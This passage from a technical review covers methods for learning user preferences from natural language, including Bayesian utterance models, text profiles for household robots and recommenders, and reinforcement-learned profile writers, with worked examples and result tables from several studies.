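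The model treats the customer's words, u, as evidence about the preference vector θ in the usual Bayesian way: the probability of θ given u is proportional to the probability that a customer with that θ would have said u. People speak for two reasons in this model, to get the right flight now and to let the listener know what they like in general. A parameter α sets the balance:

P(u | θ, options) = α · P_action(u | θ, options) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

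The first term is high for words that distinguish the flight the customer wants from the others on offer. The second is high for words that describe θ, regardless of which flights are on offer. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5.

In an invented example, a customer is equally likely to care only about flying JetBlue or only about paying more, and the only expensive flight on offer is JetBlue's. Both kinds of customer want that flight, and "JetBlue" and "expensive" identify it equally well, so the first term is 0.5 for each word. The JetBlue fan would use the word "JetBlue" to describe their taste 90% of the time, and the other customer would use it 10% of the time. With the two terms weighted equally, the fan says "JetBlue" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the other customer says it with probability 0.30. A listener who hears "JetBlue" can therefore be 70% sure that the customer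 is the fan, compared with 50% from knowing only which flight the customer wants.

The situation matters because it can limit the speaker's choice of words. If the other flights cost almost as much, "the expensive one" would no longer identify the right flight, and both customers would have to name the airline. The first term would then be 1 for both, and the listener's confidence would fall to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or 63%.

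To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One worker played a customer and was given a randomly drawn vector of eight weights for features such as carrier, price and stops. The other played the booking assistant. Each game had up to six rounds, with three flights per round. As in the robot game, real people wrote the messages, but the preferences were not their own. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages, such as "jetblue one" and "anything but american".

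Held-out accuracy is the share of 1,000 random sets of three flights in which the inferred weights pick the same flight as the true weights. Guessing would give about 33%. A version of the model that used only the flight a message referred to reached 52.8%, one that treated the message only as a description of θ reached 57.8%, and the full model reached 59.1%. Knowing three randomly chosen weights out of eight exactly would give 60.2%.

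Most of the gain therefore comes from treating a request as a description of the customer. Adding evidence from the flight adds 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant improvement. People mention their strongest preferences first, so their words help most in the early rounds. Later they tend to repeat themselves, while each new flight still provides information about all eight weights. The test games were the 91 in which the human pairs had scored highest, so the messages came from people who had communicated unusually well.

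Even a detailed message can leave some ambiguity. Lin and colleagues note that when customers tried to describe their whole reward function, the trade-offs between features stayed unclear. They also found no reliable way to tell whether "the cheap jetblue flight" expresses a general preference or only identifies a particular flight. Always choosing the better of the two partial models would have raised accuracy to 62.9%.

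### Letting people name the dimensions

In all the experiments so far, the researchers chose the features, so no weight could represent anything else a participant cared about. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the dimensions themselves. An annotator watches two videos of a robot arm doing the same task, types the qualities worth comparing, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and says which video is better on each.

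Asking for separate judgements about hygiene and dropping avoids questions that have no good answer. Suppose one robot plates a piece of toast with its gripper and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. To say which is better overall, an annotator must weigh hygiene against dropping, and the next annotator may weigh them differently. Separate judgements record both that the first robot was less hygienic and that the second dropped the toast.

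The reward model is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text. Its input is the video and the question "What is the score for" followed by the annotator's own label, and its output is a single number, r. Training applies the Bradley–Terry model to one label l at a time:

P(A over B on l) = σ(r(A | l) − r(B | l))

Each score belongs to a named quality, so it can't be rotated into a mixture of qualities, as columns learned from overall choices can. Because the label enters as text, the network can apply what it has already learned about words to related labels such as "fast" and "speed", without needing a fixed list of labels.

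A second network controls the robot. Torne and colleagues train it on recorded attempts, each labelled with its scores on a few representative qualities, so that it learns what an attempt with given scores looks like. A user then requests the scores they want. The request for toast is something like "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1", with each number in standard deviations from the average attempt.

On four tasks with a real robot, this method had an average success rate of 75%. The next best method, which imitated the original demonstrations and successful attempts, reached 37%. Training on overall preferences reached 34% even when annotators supplied about as many judgements, so the number of labels does not explain the gap.

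It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from people's freedom to name the qualities. According to the appendix, the researchers had fixed the qualities in advance for three of the four real tasks, although other passages describe one of those, folding shorts, as freeform. In the simulated tasks, the reward model had a separate output for each quality and took no text. That leaves the toast task, where annotators produced 41 different labels across 295 pairs of videos. The method succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 10% for overall preferences with a matching number of judgements. The difference is large, but each method was tried only 20 times. The annotators were people, though Torne and colleagues don't report how many.

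The method learns what "smooth" and "fast" look like, but not how much a particular person cares about each. Someone who wants the table set "quickly, but don't bang the plates" has to turn that into target scores themselves. The paper leaves choosing those scores automatically to future work.

### Preferences kept as written rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system for household assistants that avoids choosing numerical values for preferences. It stores what a person likes as a textual profile, a numbered list of rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". A language model reads the rules together with a request and a list of possible actions, and picks an action.

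CLIPR begins with a few sample requests without answers. The language model looks for ways the possible actions differ, such as hot or cold drinks, asks the user about those it can't yet settle, and then writes the rules. A component called the critic then tracks how often the user accepts the system's decisions. If accuracy in the latest batch falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the running average, the critic may ask the user a question and propose revised rules. For example, if earlier batches averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the threshold would be 65%. The revised rules take effect only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the user has already judged.

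This last check is a useful addition to a textual profile because it tests the words against choices before the system adopts them. However, it requires the user to accept or correct every decision, and the experiments used stored labels in place of that feedback.

In their main tests, Hyk and Saisubramanian used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, in place of human users. They adapted three existing sets of household tasks and gave each a fixed artificial preference profile, which the model followed when playing the user. CLIPR chose the preferred action 83% of the time on kitchen requests, 67% on fetching objects and 48% on tidying. GATE, an earlier system that also asks questions but keeps the raw transcript instead of writing rules, scored 64%, 60% and 34%. The comparison somewhat favours CLIPR because its critic kept learning from mistakes after the questions ended.

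The rules often worked when a different language model read them, sometimes better than the rules that model had written itself. This is an advantage over a vector, which can't be interpreted without the feature map it was fitted with. The weak result on tidying may reflect a limit of the format, because the artificial user had a preferred place for each category of object and a short list of rules can't easily cover them all.

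In a separate study, 30 people aged 18 to 30 answered up to five questions before the systems made decisions in 55 kitchen scenarios. Fourteen of the scenarios resembled the sample requests, and 41 were deliberately different. Hyk and Saisubramanian also report results for a simulated user on the same scenarios. CIPHER, the third system in the table, infers preferences from a user's corrections. The table gives two figures for it on familiar scenarios with a simulated user, one for each of two versions.

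| Share of preferred actions chosen | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenarios, real participants | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Familiar scenarios, simulated user | 94.6% | 100.0% | 73.2%, 75.0% |
| New scenarios, real participants | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| New scenarios, simulated user | 97.6% | 96.3% | 92.7% |

With real participants, CLIPR was clearly better than GATE on familiar scenarios, but its lead on new ones was not statistically significant. Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. However, the study used "a fixed preference profile" across the three systems, and each scenario had one correct answer. The percentages therefore seem to measure how well a system recovered that profile through conversation with a person, not how well it learned the person's own tastes.

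The simulated user was much easier to learn from than the human participants. CLIPR scored about ten points higher with it, and on familiar scenarios GATE went from well behind CLIPR with people to a perfect score with the simulated user. GATE could ask the simulated user 15 questions and the participants only five, which probably explains part of its improvement. The simulated user was also given its complete profile and told never to invent a preference. Real people have to work out what they prefer before they can say it, and some of Morris and colleagues' participants did that worse than chance.

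## Encoding text profiles, tested on recorded consumer behaviour

Shops and review sites hold large records of what people bought and how they rated it. These records reflect people's real preferences, rather than ones assigned by an experimenter or simulated by a language model, so they are a good check on methods that work well with simulated users. Given a text about someone's tastes, an encoder should be able to score every item and rank near the top the ones that the person went on to buy or rate highly.

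Records of consumer behaviour rarely include people's own descriptions of their preferences, because hardly anyone who reviews a film on Amazon also writes down what kinds of films they like. Researchers have mostly used substitutes, such as the titles of the films a person reviewed, or a profile that a language model wrote from the reviews. Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models such as PaLM, Llama 2 and even GPT-2. Far stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the methods of that time with each other.

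### Learning which differences in text matter

A text encoder gives every text an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), who study group decisions based on free-form opinions, point out that standard embeddings measure semantic similarity rather than preferential similarity, in which a text lies closer to a person the more that person agrees with it. Recommendation needs preferential similarity, so it isn't enough to embed a written profile and recommend the items with the nearest descriptions. "I love horror films" and "I can't stand horror films" share a subject and most of their words, but their writers want opposite recommendations. Embeddings still carry a coarse signal about preferences because the two kinds of similarity are correlated.

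*Language Representations Can Be What Recommenders Need* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses records of behaviour to correct the embeddings. A frozen language model turns the title of each item i into a vector zᵢ. A user's vector zᵤ is the average of the vectors of the items in their history. A single matrix W maps both vectors into a "behaviour space", and an item's score for a user is the cosine of the angle between Wzᵤ and Wzᵢ. Training adjusts W so that items people chose score higher than randomly drawn items they didn't choose.

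Apart from the division by the vectors' lengths, which the cosine adds, the score is

(Wzᵤ)·(Wzᵢ) = (WᵀWzᵤ)·zᵢ

This is linear utility again, with zᵢ as the feature map and θ = WᵀWzᵤ as the preference vector. All users share W, so it captures which differences between titles matter to customers in general. For example, films with gay themes were scattered across the original space, but the mapping moved them closer together because the same people tended to watch them.

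Sheng and colleagues tested the map on Amazon records by measuring the share of a user's held-out items that appeared among the top 20 recommendations. For films, the map reached 10.3% using Llama 2 embeddings, compared with 8.5% for LightGCN, an established recommender that learns from patterns of behaviour and ignores titles. For books, LightGCN was slightly ahead, at 7.2% to 6.6%. Film recommendations made from embeddings without any map reached only 5.5%, which supports Blair and colleagues' warning. AlphaRec, a fuller model that replaces W with a small neural network and adds information about who chose what, reached 12.2%.

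These tests involve no stated preferences, since each user is represented by an average of titles. Sheng and colleagues added a stated wish in a separate experiment with AlphaRec. ChatGPT wrote one query for each test user's single held-out item, and the system mixed the query's vector with the user's history in proportions α and 1 − α. On a set of film ratings, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in the top five rose from 8% to 47%. The gain is large, but the task is close to search, because a request for one particular film is much easier to act on than a general account of someone's taste.

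This approach probably handles dislikes poorly. If a sentence and a film have the same embedding, their cosine is 1, the highest possible score, whatever W is. So "I can't stand horror films" leads to the right recommendations only if the encoder already places it far from horror films, and training W on titles doesn't teach it to handle "can't stand".

A recommender can also combine the embedding of a written profile with a user embedding learned from behaviour. *ProMax* (2026) argues that the common practice of forcing the two into the same format reduces a rich text to a minor extra feature and leaves the recommender dependent on sparse records. It uses the profiles to guide the recommender's training instead of using them as inputs.

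### Checking descriptions against a stated preference

An entailment model estimates how likely one text is to imply another. It should find, for instance, that a description of *The Lion King* implies "animated" and that a description of *Titanic* does not. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) presents PEBOL, a system that uses such a model to turn a person's answers into scores. PEBOL asks yes-or-no questions such as "Are you interested in movies with patriotic themes?" and records a yes as "patriotism" and a no as "not patriotism".

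PEBOL keeps a separate belief about the utility of every item, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each belief is a Beta distribution, which two numbers α and β describe and whose average is α/(α + β). Both numbers start at 1, so every item starts with an expected utility of 0.5. After each answer, the entailment model gives the probability w that the item's description implies the recorded preference, and the system updates

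α ← α + w, β ← β + (1 − w)

Suppose the user says yes to animated films, and w is 0.9 for *The Lion King* and 0.1 for *Titanic*. The expected utilities become 1.9/3 = 0.63 and 1.1/3 = 0.37. If the user then says no to musicals, and w for "not musical" is 0.2 for *The Lion King* and 0.8 for *Titanic*, the expected utilities become 2.1/4 = 0.525 and 1.9/4 = 0.475.

After T answers, an item's expected utility is (1 + the sum of its w values)/(2 + T). The denominator is the same for every item, so ranking by expected utility means ranking by the sum of the entailment probabilities. This utility is again linear, with one feature per answer and a weight of 1 on each, so a mild liking counts as much as a strong one. It also can't represent an exception, such as one introduced by "unless". The spread of the beliefs affects only what the system asks next. Some of the strategies that Austin and colleagues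 tried favour items that are uncertain but could turn out to be very good, and a language model then writes a question about some aspect of the chosen item.

The PEBOL experiments used 100 films, 100 Philadelphia restaurants and 100 recipes. Each user's score was 1 divided by the rank of the item the user liked, or 0 if that item was not in the top ten, so random guessing would average about 0.03. After ten questions, PEBOL's best averages were 0.27 for restaurants, 0.18 for films and 0.17 for recipes. Gemini Pro, which received all the descriptions in its prompt and ran the conversation by itself, scored 0.17, 0.15 and 0.16 respectively.

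The descriptions came from real datasets, but GPT-3.5 played each user, with instructions to like exactly one item and answer accordingly, so the experiment did not test this kind of encoding on recorded behaviour. It also can't separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of the choice of questions. When Austin and colleagues stopped giving PEBOL's question writer a list of the aspects it had already used, the restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16, about the level of Gemini Pro. Avoiding repeated questions may therefore explain as much of PEBOL's advantage as the entailment scores do.

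### Filling in a table

A language model can also read a profile and fill in a row of named columns. For a viewer who loves emotional films and isn't into action, it might enter a high value under emotional depth and a low one under action, and leave humour blank. The film example used the same arrangement, but its encoder had to set "love" to 1 and "like" to 0.5 arbitrarily. A predictor fitted to recorded ratings can instead learn how much a high value in a column raises a rating, and a blank cell can stay distinct from a zero.

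In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compare three versions of the same information: a matrix of which users interacted with which items, free-form text profiles, and columns that a language model derived from the profiles. Collaborative filtering, the standard approach, infers a person's tastes from people with similar records. Predictors based on text did substantially better than collaborative filtering for users with little history and remained competitive as the histories grew. The columns kept most of the text's predictive signal.

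If that finding holds up beyond a workshop paper, most of what a profile contributes to prediction fits into a compact set of attributes. Conditions and exceptions would then add little on average, though they could still matter a lot to the people who state them. Cruz and colleagues also found that combining all three versions consistently predicted best, so behaviour and profiles each seem to contain information about people's tastes that the other lacks.

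### Leaving the preference in the prompt

Radlinski and colleagues proposed skipping the vector and giving the text directly to a language model. The model has already learned what "unless" and "can't stand" mean, nobody has to choose the columns, and the model needs no training data for a new user. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea, unusually, with texts that people had written about themselves.

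In one study, researchers asked 153 paid raters to write a short paragraph about the films they liked and another about those they disliked, and then to name five films of each kind. Each rater later rated 40 films. Twenty were picked at random, and the other 20 came from two recommenders, one using the listed films and the other using the written text.

The language model was a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. Its prompt contained the rater's description, and each film's score was the probability the model gave to its title as the continuation. The best-performing prompt also included three other raters' descriptions and the films they liked. The table reports NDCG, which is higher when the films a rater rated highly are near the top of the first ten, and is 1 for a perfect order.

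| Method | Information about the rater | 20 random films | Films not yet seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Most popular first | None | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| EASE (collaborative filtering) | Listed films | 0.592 | 0.559 |
| WRMF (collaborative filtering) | Listed films | 0.644 | 0.573 |
| PaLM | Listed films | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| PaLM | Written description | 0.650 | 0.571 |
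| PaLM | Both | 0.640 | 0.570 |

The description did about as well as the list of films and took much less effort. Raters typically spent 67 seconds describing what they liked and 174 seconds finding five films they liked. PaLM had no special training in recommendation, whereas the collaborative filtering methods had learned from a large set of ratings.

But "competitive" is a modest claim here. The margins of error, around 0.03 or 0.04, are too large to rank the better methods, and even the lead over recommending popular films is small. The descriptions may be partly responsible, since many were no more specific than "I like comedy movies because i feel happy whenever i watch them".

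Sanner and colleagues also report that adding dislikes didn't help. But for the written descriptions, the published scores and margins of error with and without dislikes are identical to three decimal places on all four sets of films, which looks more like a copying mistake than a finding. For listed films, the figures do differ, but adding the disliked ones made no meaningful difference.

Keeping preferences as text also takes more computation, because the language model has to process the profile again for each candidate film. Austin and colleagues limited their experiments to 100 items partly because Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 needed all the descriptions in the prompt. Once a system has computed a vector, it can score a whole catalogue with simple arithmetic, which is a strong reason for large shops to keep using vectors.

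### Training a model to read profiles

In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Jerome Ramos and colleagues trained a language model on profiles and ratings together. Their system, UPR (User Profile Recommendation), implements an idea proposed by Radlinski and colleagues. The data cover 4,811 people who reviewed films on Amazon and 9,765 who reviewed hotels on TripAdvisor.

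Since none of them had written a profile, UPR builds one from their reviews. It first identifies the feature that each review is about, such as "pool" in "the swimming pool is fantastic", and gives each feature f a score:

U(f) = |r(f)| × cov(f) × sig(f)

Here r(f) is the user's average rating, from −1 to 1, for items with that feature; cov(f) is the share of the user's items that have it; and sig(f) measures how consistent the ratings are. Because the formula uses the absolute value of r(f), a strongly disliked feature can also rank highly. Llama 2 or Mistral then reads up to five reviews for each of the top five features and writes a profile of at most 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

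The recommender is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which Ramos and colleagues trained to predict a user's rating from a profile and a film's title. With Llama 2's profiles, its predictions for films were off by 0.678 stars on average, compared with 0.686 for matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns a user embedding from ratings. Matrix factorisation was slightly better on a measure that penalises large errors more. Replacing the user embedding with a short text therefore lost almost no accuracy.

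Ramos and colleagues tested whether users could change their recommendations by editing their profiles. They took 200 profiles that did not mention a particular feature and had Mistral add a liking for it. UPR then ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without. The share of items with the feature in the top ten rose for every feature they tried, on both datasets. They expected adding a dislike to be harder, because the average rating was 4 out of 5 and most of the profiles contained only likes.

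### The 2026 reproduction

Mamie and van den Bergh rebuilt UPR from the published code and profiles and came close to the original accuracy, with an average error of 0.687 stars on films. But their further tests raise doubts about how useful that accuracy is to someone who wants different recommendations.

Their edit test, described briefly earlier, began with the profile "I like romantic comedies with authentic love stories and lighthearted romance". A weak edit kept the romantic comedies but added action scenes and thrillers. A strong edit replaced the whole text with a taste for crime and mystery. Inside the network, the user's representation moved smoothly in the expected direction with each edit. The predicted ratings also changed, but by nearly the same amount for every genre:

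| Films (110 of each) | Predicted rating before | Change after weak edit | Change after strong edit | Change in average rank after strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | +0.186 | +0.059 | 0.0 |
| Action | 4.008 | +0.195 | +0.066 | 3.9 places down |
| Crime | 3.999 | +0.204 | +0.086 | 3.9 places up |

Crime films gained slightly more than the others, which is the right direction, but the differences between genres were well within what chance would produce. An earlier run with 40 films per genre gave a borderline result, which disappeared when Mamie and van den Bergh nearly tripled the number of films. Even after the strong edit, romance still had the highest average prediction.

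To see why, they had the model rate 24 items for each of 25 real profiles and divided the variation in the predictions into three parts:

predicted rating = average + profile effect + item effect + interaction

The profile effect raises or lowers every film by the same amount for a given user, so it can't change the order of that user's recommendations. The item effect is the same for all users, so only the interaction can put crime films first for one person and romances first for another. With only titles as input, the interaction accounted for 4.1% of the variation, and with descriptions it accounted for 16.1%. The profile effect accounted for nearly half in both cases, so UPR had mostly learned from a profile how generously the person rated films.

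Mamie and van den Bergh designed the steering test described earlier to find out where an edit fails. Adding the crime direction at the last layer would not have changed the order of the films. The score there is a weighted sum of the activations h, with weights v, so adding α times a direction d changes every film's score by the same amount, α(v·d). The researchers therefore steered at three earlier layers, and only at the words of the profile, so that later layers could still combine the change with the text about each film.

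Steering at a strength of 1 raised the probe's probability that the user preferred crime from 6% to 55%, and at 2 it reached 95%. But at a strength of 8, the average predicted rating of crime films had fallen slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average rank had moved only from 176.9 to 176.8. The other two layers gave the same result. Steering along a random direction did affect the output, which confirmed that the steering was reaching the rest of the network.

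The representation didn't reflect users' real tastes very well either. Profiles formed clear groups in a map of the activations, but these apparently reflected the wording of the profiles rather than types of viewer. Mamie and van den Bergh labelled 1,500 users by the main genre of the films they had reviewed and compared these labels with the groups. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance, was 0.0008. A simple classifier trained to recover the main genre from the activations was right 45% of the time, whereas always guessing romance would have been right 53% of the time.

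An explanation that highlighted the words that most affected a prediction would have been just as misleading. Genre words had about half as much influence as other words in the profile, and the most influential word was "widescreen". Shuffling the words of the profiles left this pattern largely the same.

The most damaging result for UPR comes from the ranking test described earlier, which places one liked film among 99 others. The table gives the liked film's average position, where 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is chance.

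| Method | Trained to | Average position | Liked film ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Rank films | 0.806 | 13.0% |
| Most popular first | (no training) | 0.697 | 6.0% |
| Matrix factorisation | Predict ratings | 0.547 | 2.0% |
| UPR, titles only | Predict ratings | 0.542 | 1.5% |
| UPR, titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 0.510 | 1.5% |

Recommending the same popular films to everyone easily beat UPR. Mamie and van den Bergh still conclude that the profiles let users steer predictions towards something that better reflects reality. They are more accurate in their analysis, where they write that an edit controls how generously users "are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

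This doesn't strictly refute the original edit test, because the reproduction didn't repeat that test. Ramos and colleagues averaged over 200 full-length profiles and looked at the top ten, while the reproduction followed edits to one short handwritten profile. A small effect could show up in the larger test but not the smaller one. But a system that barely distinguishes films a user liked from films they never chose can't be giving that user much control.

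### The objective or the text

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective, since UPR learned only from films that users had chosen to review. The data contain no horror films paired with people who avoid horror, so the model has little chance to learn what a mismatch looks like. It can predict the ratings fairly well by adding the user's generosity as a rater to the film's general quality. The original evaluation didn't reveal this problem because it too ranked only films that the user had chosen.

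Two other results in the reproduction support this explanation. Ordinary matrix factorisation, which uses no text, also fell to nearly chance level when trained to predict ratings, while a version trained to rank did best of all. Mamie and van den Bergh also replaced the user's profile with other people's reviews of the film, so that the model had no information about the user. The average error grew from 0.784 to 0.879 stars, but the ranking score rose slightly, from 0.929 to 0.934. One would expect this if the profile mainly indicated how generously the user rated films.

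The evidence shows that a rating objective is enough to cause the failure, but not that the profiles would have worked with a better objective. GPT-2 may be too small to match a taste to a description, or the profiles may contain too little about what people like. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, argue that profiles from language models without special training lead to weak recommendations. They propose training the whole system, from writing the profile to making the recommendation.

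The test that Mamie and van den Bergh suggest is to keep the profiles and train the same kind of model to rank. For each film i that a user liked, the trainer would draw a film j that the user never interacted with and minimise

−log σ(s(profile, i) − s(profile, j))

where s is the model's score. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a profile in place of θ. If the objective was at fault, the retrained model should rank held-out films well, and changing a profile from romance to crime should move crime films up the list.

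Beating chance would not show that the model uses the profile, because the liked films in the ranking test were about twice as popular as the others. A model could reach roughly 0.70 just by learning which films are popular. A useful control would be to give each user someone else's profile. If the ranking stays equally good, the model isn't using the text. In that case, the next step would be to try a larger model and profiles that users wrote themselves, which would show whether GPT-2 or the generated text was the problem.

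Earlier work gives some reason to expect the retrained model to do better. Sheng and colleagues trained their map to separate chosen items from random ones, and it produced good rankings from plain titles. But the titles of films someone has watched are a record of behaviour, so this result doesn't show whether a description of the person's taste would work as well.

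## Decoding user embeddings and histories into profiles

To tell people what a recommender has inferred about them, engineers have to put a user embedding, or the behaviour history behind it, into words. Templates that work for named tags don't work for an embedding, because its coordinates have no names. Engineers can instead train a language model to interpret the embedding, or give a language model the history and ask for a summary.

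### Asking a language model about a vector

A language model begins by converting each word or word fragment of its input into a vector. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) built ELM, which inserts a user embedding among these vectors in place of a word in the prompt. An adapter, here a small two-layer network, first converts the embedding into the kind of vector the model expects. One can then ask the model to describe the person the embedding represents.

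An untrained adapter's output is meaningless to the language model, so Tennenholtz and colleagues trained ELM in two stages. They first trained only the adapter, keeping the language model (a small version of Google's PaLM 2) frozen, and then trained both together. They found this two-stage procedure essential for training to converge. For film descriptions, the stages took 20,000 and 300,000 steps.

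The data were 25 million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. One version of ELM took vectors computed from plots and reviews and learned 24 tasks about films, such as summarising a plot, writing a negative review or comparing two films. Another learned to write user profiles from embeddings based on ratings alone. MovieLens has no written profiles, so a larger model, PaLM 2-L, wrote them. Given five films a user had rated highly and five rated poorly, it described a person with those tastes in ten bullet points. ELM learned to produce the same text from the user embedding, without seeing the titles.

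Tennenholtz and colleagues then checked whether the text agreed with the vector. They measured *semantic consistency* by embedding the generated text and calculating its cosine similarity to the original vector. To measure *behavioural consistency*, they had a separate ranker order items using only the text and compared that order with real ratings. On the film tasks, the cosines ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 and the rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.96. In a further experiment on Amazon clothing, user profiles scored 0.89 for semantic and 0.87 for behavioural consistency, and paid raters gave them 0.84 out of 1 for consistency with the user.

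The results of these checks can differ from human judgement. When ELM described the similarities between two films, the cosine was 0.86 and the rank correlation 0.83, but raters gave the text only 0.37 for consistency with the plots. When it described what a film had in common with its nearest neighbour, both automatic scores were the lowest of all, at 0.77 and 0.46, yet raters gave the text 0.91. So text can match a vector and still be a poor description.

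When applied to user profiles, the behavioural check probably handles dislikes poorly, because the ranker scores each item by how close the item's embedding is to the profile's. This is a weakness because half of the evidence behind each film profile is films the user disliked.

The profiles that ELM learned to imitate also contain errors, which a perfect imitation would reproduce. In one example from the Amazon data, a reviewer with a large head praises a soft hat that fits. The profile PaLM 2-L wrote for this person includes two invented details, their shoe size and a dislike of wearing socks in summer, neither of which appears in the review printed beside it.

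### Text as the only route

ELM leaves the recommender unchanged. The vector still determines the recommendations, so errors in the text don't affect them. In *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation*, Dai, Zhou and Joachims (2024) proposed replacing the vector with a written profile. In their language-based factorization model, one language model (the encoder) writes the profile from a user's ratings, and another (the decoder) makes predictions from the profile alone. The decoder therefore can't use any information that the profile leaves out.

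Dai and colleagues tested this on 300 MovieLens users, with 2,700 test cases for each of three tasks. The second model had to predict a film's rating, pick which of two films the user had rated higher, or pick which of two the user had watched. They compared its accuracy with that of a language model that read the ratings directly. With Llama 2 13B, the bottleneck caused no systematic loss of accuracy on the two tasks with pairs of films. On rating prediction, reading the ratings directly was more accurate when the history was long.

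Even a short profile captured much of the relevant information. When users had rated 30 films, lengthening the profile from 50 to 200 words had no consistent effect on accuracy. Predictions of what people had watched were the most accurate, and longer profiles somewhat improved predictions of which film a person preferred. Dai and colleagues suggest that short profiles mostly describe the types of film a person watches and have little room to explain why the person rates one film above another.

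Matrix factorisation overtook the text method as data from other users accumulated. Neither language model had been trained for the task, so they couldn't learn from those users. Dai and colleagues concluded that the next step was to train both models.

In the 2026 reproduction of profile-based recommendation, editing a user's profile barely changed the ranking, even though any edit was expected to affect the recommendations because the recommender receives information about the user only through the profile text.

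### No profile to imitate

Models usually learn to summarise by imitating good summaries of many documents, but there is no agreed way to summarise a user. "Loves emotional films" and "prefers character-driven dramas to action" might both describe the same viewer fairly, but a model trained to reproduce one would be penalised for writing the other. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, add that no training set of such summaries exists and that collecting one would raise privacy concerns.

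Reinforcement learning can train a model to write profiles using only a score for each one, by making high-scoring profiles more likely. RLPF (Reinforcement Learning from Prediction Feedback) bases the score on what the person did next. A small Gemini model reads 50 of a user's activities, such as films watched and the ratings given, and writes a summary. A larger, frozen Gemini model reads only the summary and picks the user's next activity from four options. The summary scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, plus a small reward for brevity. Wu and colleagues use four options because a model asked to name the next film would almost never be right, which would leave the summariser almost nothing to learn from.

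Training raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 72% for films, from 66% to 71% for books and from 48% to 56% for places reviewed on Google. The larger model scored 73%, 53% and 51% when it read all 50 activities instead, so the summaries almost matched the full record for films and did better for books and places. They were also 74% shorter on average. The trained summaries did better than untrained ones in 16 of the 19 tests with tasks or datasets not used in training.

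### How BLUE scores a profile

If a profile is scored only on whether it leads to the right answer, two profiles that both do so get the same score, even if one is much more informative. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents BLUE, which adds a finer score from an embedding model.

For each user, a small language model (Gemma 3 1B) reads the purchase history with its ratings and writes eight different profiles of up to 200 words. A frozen text encoder then embeds each profile twice, once by itself and once together with the user's ten most recent purchases. It also embeds the item the user bought next and 128 other items. Let e be the embedding of the profile, h⁺ that of the next item and hⱼ those of the others. The main part of the reward is

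log [ exp(cos(e, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(cos(e, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(e, hⱼ)/τ)) ]

where τ is 0.07. The reward rises as the profile gets closer to the next item and further from the others. With only one other item, h⁻, the fraction inside the logarithm is σ((cos(e, h⁺) − cos(e, h⁻))/τ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with cos/τ as the utility. The embedded profile thus plays the part of θ. If its cosine is 0.60 with the next item and 0.50 with the other, the probability of choosing the next item is 0.81 and the reward is log 0.81 = −0.21. A vague profile equally close to both gets log 0.5 = −0.69.

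BLUE averages this with a second term in the opposite direction, which compares the next item with the profiles of other users in the same training batch. It then adds 1 if the small language model, given only the profile, picks the right item in a multiple-choice question.

The final step compares the profiles written for the same user. Each profile's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four profiles have embedding rewards of −3, −3, −3 and −4, and only the first leads to the right multiple-choice answer, which adds 1 to its reward. The totals are then −2, −3, −3 and −4. Their average is −3 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first profile more likely and the last less likely. It doesn't need an example of the best profile, because it only compares these profiles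 with each other. A penalty for moving too far from the original language model keeps the text fluent.

BLUE computes the user's embedding from text that its language model writes, whereas ELM translates an existing user embedding. BLUE's language model never receives a vector as input.

### BLUE's results and ablations

Tan and colleagues trained BLUE only on Amazon clothing purchases, then tested it on other kinds of product and on Google reviews of places in New York. The task was to rank the user's actual next item among 99 random ones. The table gives the share of users whose actual next item ranked in the top ten, which would be 10% by chance. LangPTune is the end-to-end method by Gao and colleagues mentioned earlier.

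| What the frozen encoder reads | Clothing | Books | Electronics | Sports | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 17.5% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Untrained profile | 20.6% | 39.8% | 19.8% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| LangPTune profile | 25.3% | 40.3% | 21.7% | 34.1% | 30.1% |
| BLUE profile | 26.6% | 46.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% | 36.7% |
| Last ten items and untrained profile | 25.5% | 44.2% | 23.7% | 34.5% | 38.7% |
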